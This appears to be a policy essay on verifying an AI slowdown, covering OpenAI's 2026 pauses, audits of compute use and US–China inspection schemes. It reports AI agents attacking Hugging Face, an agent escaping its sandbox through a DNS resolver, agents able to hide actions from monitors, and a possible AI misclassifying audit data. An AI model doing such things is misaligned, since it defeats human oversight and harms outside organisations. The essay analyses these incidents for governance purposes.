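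OpenAI promised a share of the computing power it already had, not of what it would buy later, so the promise was less generous than it sounds. If its computing power had doubled every year, the promised amount would have been only 2.5% of the total after three years.

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI didn't deliver even that, and that the company's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Quartz noted that, according to one of them, OpenAI never settled whether the promise meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year. A later New Yorker investigation, summarised in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, put the team's actual share at 1–2%.

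Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded their team within days. Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute" (quoted in Lawfare). By August, at least eight more people who worked on the safety of future, more powerful AI had left, including co-founder John Schulman, according to another Fortune article (2024).

Most of this comes from unnamed sources and people who had quit, and disbanding one team doesn't end all safety work at a company. Still, a slowdown would rely on promises like this one. OpenAI hadn't defined what it was promising, outsiders couldn't check whether the team got its chips, and the company faced no penalty if it didn't. The team was also competing with capability research running at full speed. A slowdown would remove some of that competition, but it wouldn't fix the other problems with the promise.

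### Two pauses in 2026

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are better evidence of what a company does with extra time, because OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable research.

On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that a swarm of its agents was attacking Hugging Face and shut the swarm down. It then stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. For two weeks from late July, it also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) on the latest models it planned to release.

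OpenAI announced this on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its second reason for slowing down was early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might be able to hack at the "Critical" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and it was using smaller runs to test its safeguards and see how the models behaved.

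Most of the work OpenAI describes is security engineering. Staff put stronger barriers around code that models write, cut the riskier jobs off from the internet, and removed shared services that an attacker might exploit. They also extended automatic monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which OpenAI's stronger models use tools. If a monitor raises a top-priority alert, staff should stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

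Some of the effort went to alignment. OpenAI applied its alignment methods at more stages of training, and it moved safety and alignment jobs to the new secure systems before other research. But part of the monitoring relies on reading a model's chain of thought, and Fortune (2026) pointed out that research by Anthropic and others shows the chain of thought isn't always an accurate guide to a model's goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions in the chain of thought.

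Anthropic argued at the time that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for such a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that both companies were slowing some of their work and that neither was stopping. (Anthropic later delayed one training run by six weeks.)

The August measures soon proved inadequate. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent without internet access was taking a test of how well it could search for information. It found it could reach a DNS resolver, which translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. In *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, Kahn (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training and running its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had looked for others by attacking its own systems.

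OpenAI gave some of that job to AIs. Teams of agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. OpenAI fixed the flaws in its defences and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

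Outsiders had less reason to be confident. METR and Redwood had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found several new weaknesses, one of which would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but Reuters reported in late October that METR and Redwood hadn't verified this.

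OpenAI also changed its rules. Three days before training resumed, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, in which it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI was training frontier models without an internet connection. Monitoring would automatically stop a job if the model got online, and staff could halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

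OpenAI did spend the September pause on safety. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks*, a December summary of its later policy proposal, records the company's view that the pause hurt it competitively. But the work was mainly on keeping models contained, which is a different problem from giving them the right goals. It was also urgent, because OpenAI's agents were attacking other organisations and the company could hardly continue training without a fix. There would be less pressure to do safety work in a pause that began before any scandal, to study a danger that might be years away.

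As the September pause also illustrates, a company that stops running its best models takes them away from its alignment researchers too. If a slowdown is meant to let AIs do alignment research, the secure systems have to be ready before it starts, or some of the extra time will go to building them.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, allegedly for sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) dates the first report, in The Wall Street Journal, to 1 October 2026. The three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

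OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details publicly.

In an open letter on 8 October, the researchers denied mishandling information. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

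Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the three researchers shared and what the policies allowed. Both might be partly true if the researchers broke a rule while doing their jobs. A company has good reasons to protect information that would help someone steal its models.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, the researchers fear that the way OpenAI handled them has made their former colleagues afraid to disagree openly about safety. This would matter a great deal in a slowdown, because employees are the first to know if a company is using the extra time for something other than safety work, and outside evaluators learn much of what they know by talking to employees.

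### What share safety gets

Companies publish very little about how they divide money, staff or computing power between safety and everything else. People who discuss slowdowns often use percentages, but most of these are promises or assumptions:

| Figure | What it refers to | What kind of figure it is |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | OpenAI's computing power in July 2023, for superalignment | A promise |
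| 1–2% | The superalignment team's actual share | Press investigation, reported second-hand |
| About 20% | Cost of monitoring at OpenAI in 2026, relative to the computing power used to run the monitored models | The company's own estimate |
| 5% | Usual share for safety research in Gan's model | An assumption |
| 4%, against 64% for capabilities | Research that doesn't advance capabilities, in Larsen and Dean's example | An invented illustration |

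The only recent figure from a company is OpenAI's estimate that monitoring some models takes about 20% as much computing power as running them. OpenAI gives no figure for alignment research. The 1–2% figure covers a single team that no longer exists, so it would understate what OpenAI was devoting to safety overall.

The share companies now give to safety may therefore be larger or smaller than the illustrations suggest. Without a figure from before a slowdown, nobody could tell afterwards whether that share had risen.

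### Auditing the computing power

Larsen and Dean want companies to publish how they use their computing power and let an independent auditor check the figures. They break the job into three steps:

1. Logging. The company records every job that runs on its chips in a database. The entry includes how many chip-hours the job used, who ran it, on which type of chip and with which model and data. It also records whether the results feed into training.
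2. Classification. The company converts the chip-hours into a common unit, and then AIs and people sort the jobs into those that help to make models more capable and those that don't. It also estimates how much computing power sat idle because chips were broken, held in reserve or newly installed.
3. Disclosure. The company publishes the share that went to each use, and the auditor verifies it.

The common unit matters because chips differ so much in speed. Suppose, for illustration, that a new chip does three times as much work per hour as an old one. If a company used 1,000 hours on old chips for safety and 1,000 hours on new chips for capabilities, it could report an even split, but safety's real share would be 25%.

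Companies train new models on some of the output their existing models produce for customers, so the proposal counts that output separately. Otherwise, a company could generate training data for its next model and describe it as customer service.

An audit like this would have settled the argument over the 20% promise fairly easily. It would also let a company that was holding back prove it to its rivals and the public. But the figures would be only as accurate as the logs, and METR and Redwood found that agents could have hidden hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring, which is a reason to doubt the logs. A misaligned AI that helped classify the jobs might also misclassify them deliberately.

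### When safety research makes models more capable

The hardest part is separating safety work from work that makes models more capable. If researchers stop a model from cheating on the tests for its code, the model becomes more honest, but it also writes better code because it has to solve the problem. In August OpenAI listed better detection of unsafe behaviour by its reward models, and less exploitation of weak graders, among its alignment techniques. Both would probably make reinforcement learning work better in general. Alignment researchers also helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which became a standard way of making chatbots useful.

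Larsen and Dean count any job that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to give, but think the exact wording doesn't matter much as long as a company can't make large capability gains with computing power outside the cap.

Counting research that advances both safety and capabilities toward a cap on capability research makes sense if the only aim is delay, but it could be bad for alignment. Under a 15% cap, a project on cheating by models would compete with ordinary capability research for the same small allowance, and the company would be tempted to fund whichever made its models stronger. Safety research with no commercial use, such as testing whether a model is scheming, would not count toward the cap, but companies have the least reason to fund it. A narrower definition of capability research would leave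 more room for projects with both effects, but it would also make it easier for companies to pass off capability research as safety research.

The AI Futures Project's August proposal avoids the sorting by requiring companies to publish whatever they do with their safety share, so that competitors would get any capability research in it for free. This removes the competitive advantage of such research, but AI as a whole still moves faster, because every company can use a safety project's improvements to training efficiency. The group assumes that a 25% safety share advances capabilities as much as 5% spent on them directly, which brings the total to 10% with the 5% allowed for capability research. If safety spending advanced capabilities half as much as direct spending, rather than a fifth as much, the total would be 17.5%, more than Larsen and Dean's cap permits. Nobody knows the true fraction,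 and it may well differ between areas such as interpretability and honesty training.

A company could also satisfy the rule by publishing a lot of worthless safety research. Other researchers could tell that it was worthless, but an audit of chip-hours wouldn't reveal it, because a badly chosen experiment can use as much computing power as a good one. If management can change the pace of safety research tenfold, a regulator would want to see the results as well as the percentage of computing power spent on safety.

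## Whether rivals could agree on a slowdown and verify it

A government that agreed to slow AI development would want to know where its rival's chips are, what those chips are running, and what the rival's researchers are working on. With existing tools, it could locate the chips fairly well but could determine the other two only poorly.

### Finding the chips

Advanced AI chips are easier to track than most goods, because only a few companies design them and only a few factories can make them. As Astral Codex Ten describes Plan A, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips and locate the existing ones, then move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. Most existing chips are in data centres the size of small cities, each using as much electricity as a power plant produces. Inspectors should be able to find most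 of the rest through chipmakers' sales records.

Tracking new chips isn't enough, even though they will soon outnumber the old ones. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They would supplement sales records with mandatory reporting, electricity data, whistleblowers, spying, and inspections of undeclared sites.

Governments and researchers already use some of these methods. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares satellite pictures with company announcements and finds that they don't always match. American authorities have secretly put location trackers in some chip shipments they suspected were bound for China, according to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*.

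Sales records are less reliable once chips pass through resellers. American rules require exporters to find out who will end up with the chips, but C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that enforcement still has gaps. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a US House committee describes smugglers who copied serial numbers onto other servers to fool inspectors. Under a deal, the Chinese government would help inspectors at the sites it had declared. But if it wanted to cheat, it could hide chips much better than a smuggler can.

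### Seeing what they run

An inspector who has found a chip still doesn't know whether it is serving customers or training a forbidden model. Scher and colleagues would start by giving inspectors continuous physical access. Methods for checking chips remotely are at an early stage, and owners might evade them by not installing the necessary software.

A less intrusive option is a network tap, a device that copies the data passing through a cable. Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps on the cables between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% as much as the data centre. Far more data moves between the chips inside the data centre. Taps are harder to install there, and inspectors would probably have to introduce them in stages. This internal traffic matters because chips that are training a large model together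 constantly exchange data.

Chips themselves could also enforce the rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) discusses chips that stop after a set number of operations, need a licence to keep running, or connect only to a fixed group of other chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of these mechanisms aren't ready to use. They also want experts to regularly revise any limit on training computation, because better algorithms would make a fixed limit too generous. For instance, if a new model matched an old one's test scores with half the computation, the experts could lower the limit.

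Time seems to be a bigger obstacle than money. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising Daniel Kokotajlo's July interview, put the cost of the first monitoring equipment at less than ten billion dollars, plus perhaps 0.1–1% of the price of each new data centre. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the equipment Plan A relies on would take one to two years to get ready. The United States could hold back alone for only about a year, so somebody would have to start building the equipment well before the two countries reached a deal.

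### Inspectors, evaluators and secrets

Some research is hard to detect by monitoring chips, so MIRI's draft treaty relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work to find it. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

Outsiders who work inside a company may be best placed to observe what it does. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators who would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei considers this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

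This could work among American companies, which might all accept an evaluator such as METR. China would be unlikely to trust an American evaluator, and an American company would probably not want a Chinese inspector, because an inspector with an employee's access could learn how to build its models. Arms control has long had this problem. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control agreements are rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Plan A avoids much of this problem by publishing the research, which leaves few secrets for inspectors to steal.

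| What inspectors need to know | What exists in late 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Sales records, satellite images, trackers in a few shipments | A shared registry and the right to inspect undeclared sites |
| What the chips run | Companies' own logs | Widely installed taps and tamper-resistant chips that both countries trust |
| What researchers are doing | Outside evaluators at some companies, whistleblowers, spies | Inspectors whom a rival country would accept |

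### Plan A's hidden 1.5%

Plan A expects inspectors to find 98.5% of the chips, and it estimates that a hidden project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade.

In the forum discussion *Additional research for Plan A*, a reader quotes more detailed figures from the plan's supplement. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal, and the United States enforced the rules competently, China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100s' worth, before allowing for the chance that someone later discovers the hidden project.

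Alexander's 1.5% is a share of each country's own chips, while the supplement's range is a share of the world's. If the United States has nine times as much computing power as China, 1.4% of their combined total is 14% of China's chips. A hidden project of that size would be about nine times as large as one with 1.5% of China's chips.

To see how much the hidden share matters, suppose that a project with 1.5% of the chips needs exactly ten years. If secret projects also take about six times as long with a tenth of the chips, the times are:

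| Hidden share | Time to an intelligence explosion |
|---|---|
| 1.5% | 10 years |
| 3% | 5.8 years |
| 5% | 3.9 years |
| 15% | 1.7 years |

This is a rough extrapolation, and larger projects would be easier to find. Still, the deal in the scenario has to last from 2029 until 2040. If inspectors missed 3% of the chips instead of 1.5%, a hidden project that went undetected could reach an intelligence explosion about five years before the deal ends.

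Faster progress in algorithms would have a similar effect. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the estimate MIRI's team uses, then in just under four years 1.5% of the chips could do what all of them can do today. Plan A is meant to prevent this by slowing research on algorithms while letting the legal projects accumulate chips. A defender of the plan explains in the forum discussion that algorithms, unlike chips, spread to secret projects. Another reader asked what would stop a secret project from rediscovering the forbidden algorithms. The best answer is probably that it wouldn't have enough chips for the experiments.

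The defender also thinks hidden projects are much more worrying if the deal starts after AI can do all of an AI company's coding. In the scenario, the deal starts a year before that point. Under the AI Futures Project's more recent forecasts, a deal in 2029 would probably come after that point.

### How long MIRI's limits would work

MIRI's draft treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, require monitoring of training above 10²², and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s together outside a monitored site. A cluster of that size cost about $500,000 in 2025.

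An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen of them running at half that speed would take about two weeks to reach the threshold for monitoring and four years to reach the threshold above which training is illegal. An unmonitored cluster could therefore break the monitoring rule fairly easily, but not the ban.

If algorithms improved threefold every year, though, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters to keep the same assurance. The limit would fall from 16 H100 chips to about five after one year and about two after two years. After three years, even a single H100 would exceed the limit.

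Improving algorithms also affect how much a slowdown would intrude on privacy. Some critics of Plan A called its chip rules a "global panopticon". Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that governments have regulated ordinary products such as eggs and milk in a similar way for decades. That is a good answer if the rules apply only to factories and large data centres, but not if governments had to inspect home computers, which could become necessary if algorithms kept improving for long enough.

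Inspections also can't stop a country that breaks the treaty openly. Scher and colleagues propose that governments respond first with diplomacy and sanctions, and if those fail, they could disrupt the project by other means. But a country that already had the chips might build superintelligence before anyone could stop it. If the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues decided against this so that people could keep using existing AI.

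### A pause that gets harder to keep

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses game theory to work out how long two rivals could keep a pause if each was tempted to cheat. In the main example, the leader is six months ahead of the follower, and both agree to stop making AI more capable for 36 months while continuing their safety research. If the follower secretly resumes on the first day, it takes 12 months to catch up, so the leader has that long to notice and restart its own programme.

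During the pause neither country's AI improves, but both keep installing chips. In the example, the number of chips doubles every six months, so a country that cheated after a year would have four times as many as at the start. Gan assumes this would make its research about twice as fast, so it could catch up with the leader in 8.6 months. If it cheated after two years, it could catch up in 5.7 months. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to respond to cheating, even though its visible lead hasn't changed.

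Gan gives each country the same invented values for four outcomes:

- 2.5 if both keep the pause;
- 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it;
- 1.0 if both race;
- 0.6 if it waits while the other cheats.

A country caught in time ends up in a race. If p is the chance of getting caught, cheating doesn't pay as long as

1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p) ≤ 2.5

which means that p has to be at least 32%.

Catching a cheat requires more monitoring when there is less time to do it. If inspectors would uncover cheating an average of m times a month, their chance of catching it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For that chance to reach 32%, m must be at least 0.383 ÷ w. Monitoring reduces the pause's value to each country by 27 × m. Without that reduction, the pause is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept an m above 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056. The required m reaches this limit when w falls to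 6.9 months, in month 18.9 of the pause. After that, both countries would rather race than accept enough monitoring.

Changing the assumptions moves this date a great deal:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | The pause can't start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
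| Chips double every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as many chips as the leader | The pause can't start |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |

The last row describes what Gan calls matched safety research, in which the agreement also commits the follower to match the leader's safety work and inspectors check that it does. In the main example, the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. With matched research, the chance of catastrophe over a 36-month pause in Gan's simulation falls from 2.3% to 1.6%, or by about a third. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the risk assumed in the game. This makes keeping the pause more valuable and cheating less tempting, so both countries will pay for enough monitoring to sustain the pause for another six and a half months.

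Plan A's complete halt is supposed to last about five years, well past every date in the table. It would also bring the two countries' AIs close to the same level, which is a harder case in the model because a cheat would move ahead immediately. If a lead of 12 months of full-speed progress were enough to win, a pause between equals could hold only until month 12.4. But the cheat in Gan's game uses all of its chips. If Plan A's inspectors left it with only 1.5% of them, its own research would be about eight times slower by the model's square-root rule.

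Governments could also limit how many chips anyone builds, so that a growing stock of chips doesn't make cheating faster. Tom Davidson's proposal to cap total computing power therefore has this advantage over Plan A regardless of how good the inspectors are.

Gan's dates are illustrations, not forecasts, and some of the assumptions behind them are fragile. With just enough monitoring to make cheating not worthwhile, a country that cheats anyway still has a 68% chance of success. The model also treats being overtaken, even temporarily, as a decisive loss, although in the main example a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still reach top-expert level first. Even when a pause could hold, both countries will race if each expects the other to.

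The result also depends on how dangerous governments think a race would be. In Gan's simulation, racing from the start leads to catastrophe 80% of the time. At that risk, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research. The pause can then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the risk is 28% instead, the threat is believable from the start, but the pause is worth so little that it collapses almost at once.

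### When legal AI can do illegal research

Most of these checks look for forbidden training. Once AI reaches human level, models that are legal to run could also do forbidden research. An inspector might confirm that a data centre is only running existing models without learning whether they are answering customers' emails or designing a successor. To find out, inspectors would need the intrusive checks on how people use AI that MIRI's team hoped to avoid.

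Human witnesses would also become less useful for verification, because a secret laboratory with human-level AIs could operate with far fewer people. There would be fewer people to interview and fewer potential whistleblowers.

Hidden chips also become more dangerous, because they can run AI researchers as well as experiments. The reader who quoted the supplement suggests that simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁵ operations a second. On that assumption, 1.5 million H100s could run at least 1.5 million human-level minds. Nobody knows how much computing power a human-level AI will need, but even if it needs 100 times as much, the project would have 15,000 researchers.

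Under Plan A, AIs from other companies and countries would watch what each AI does and report anything suspicious to human monitors. But the plan would also keep customers' conversations private, and a customer could use one to ask an AI to do AI research. One solution would be an automated auditor that reads everything and reports only violations. According to Rodriguez and Cox, engineers still need to develop tools that can audit without exposing private data. Both countries would also have to trust that nobody had tampered with the auditor.

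An AI can invent a new training method just by thinking, but somebody has to train models to find out whether the method works. Inspectors enforcing limits on training would still catch large tests, though perhaps not small ones. Human-level AIs would make cheating easier, but they could also help inspectors by reading far more logs than humans can.

### The example of New START

The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons during the Cold War even though neither trusted the other. The last such treaty between the United States and Russia, New START, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, though the treaty lasted until February 2026.

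Verification therefore ended nearly six years before the treaty did. The two countries could tolerate that partly because a few dozen hidden warheads would hardly have changed the balance between them. A 1989 American assessment of the START treaty, which Gan cites, separates three problems: detecting a violation, judging how much it matters, and responding in time. With thousands of warheads on each side, there was usually plenty of time to respond. In an AI pause there might be only months, so even a one-year gap in inspections could let a cheat win.

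Kokotajlo also argues that nuclear weapons are very unlikely to turn on the country that owns them, whereas AIs might. That gives each country a selfish reason to slow down, whatever its rival does. He expects Plan A to resemble the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War more than a treaty that leaders sign before going home. Hundreds of officials on each side would be in constant contact, while the two governments continued to spy on each other.

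### Diplomacy in late 2026

When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed it. According to a TechRadar article also called *Pacing the Frontier*, President Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted "to keep it that way". Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would put the United States and the world in grave danger. China's foreign ministry dismissed such talk as "fearmongering".

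After a summit that month, the United States nevertheless announced a regular dialogue with China about AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel is a modest step, but officials who are used to reporting accidents to each other might find it easier to discuss inspections.

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but didn't explain what these would be. In its account of the meeting, China said both countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Neither side announced inspections of data centres or limits on training.

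China's leaders may be taking the danger more seriously than the foreign ministry's answer suggests. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theoretical journal, Qiushi, warned in November that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Leaders who believe the warning have a reason to want a deal even if they are behind in the race, though China might still refuse American inspectors.

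American voters might support a slowdown. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. The poll didn't measure whether they would accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

At home, the White House has relied on voluntary promises. AI companies signed an accord with Trump on 29 September. In December, six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work before they know exactly what to check. Still, the United States would need auditors like these to prove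 to China that its companies had slowed down.

In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", under which countries would keep humans in control of AI, disclose risks and incidents, and accept independent checks. Burnham plans to pursue it in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies.
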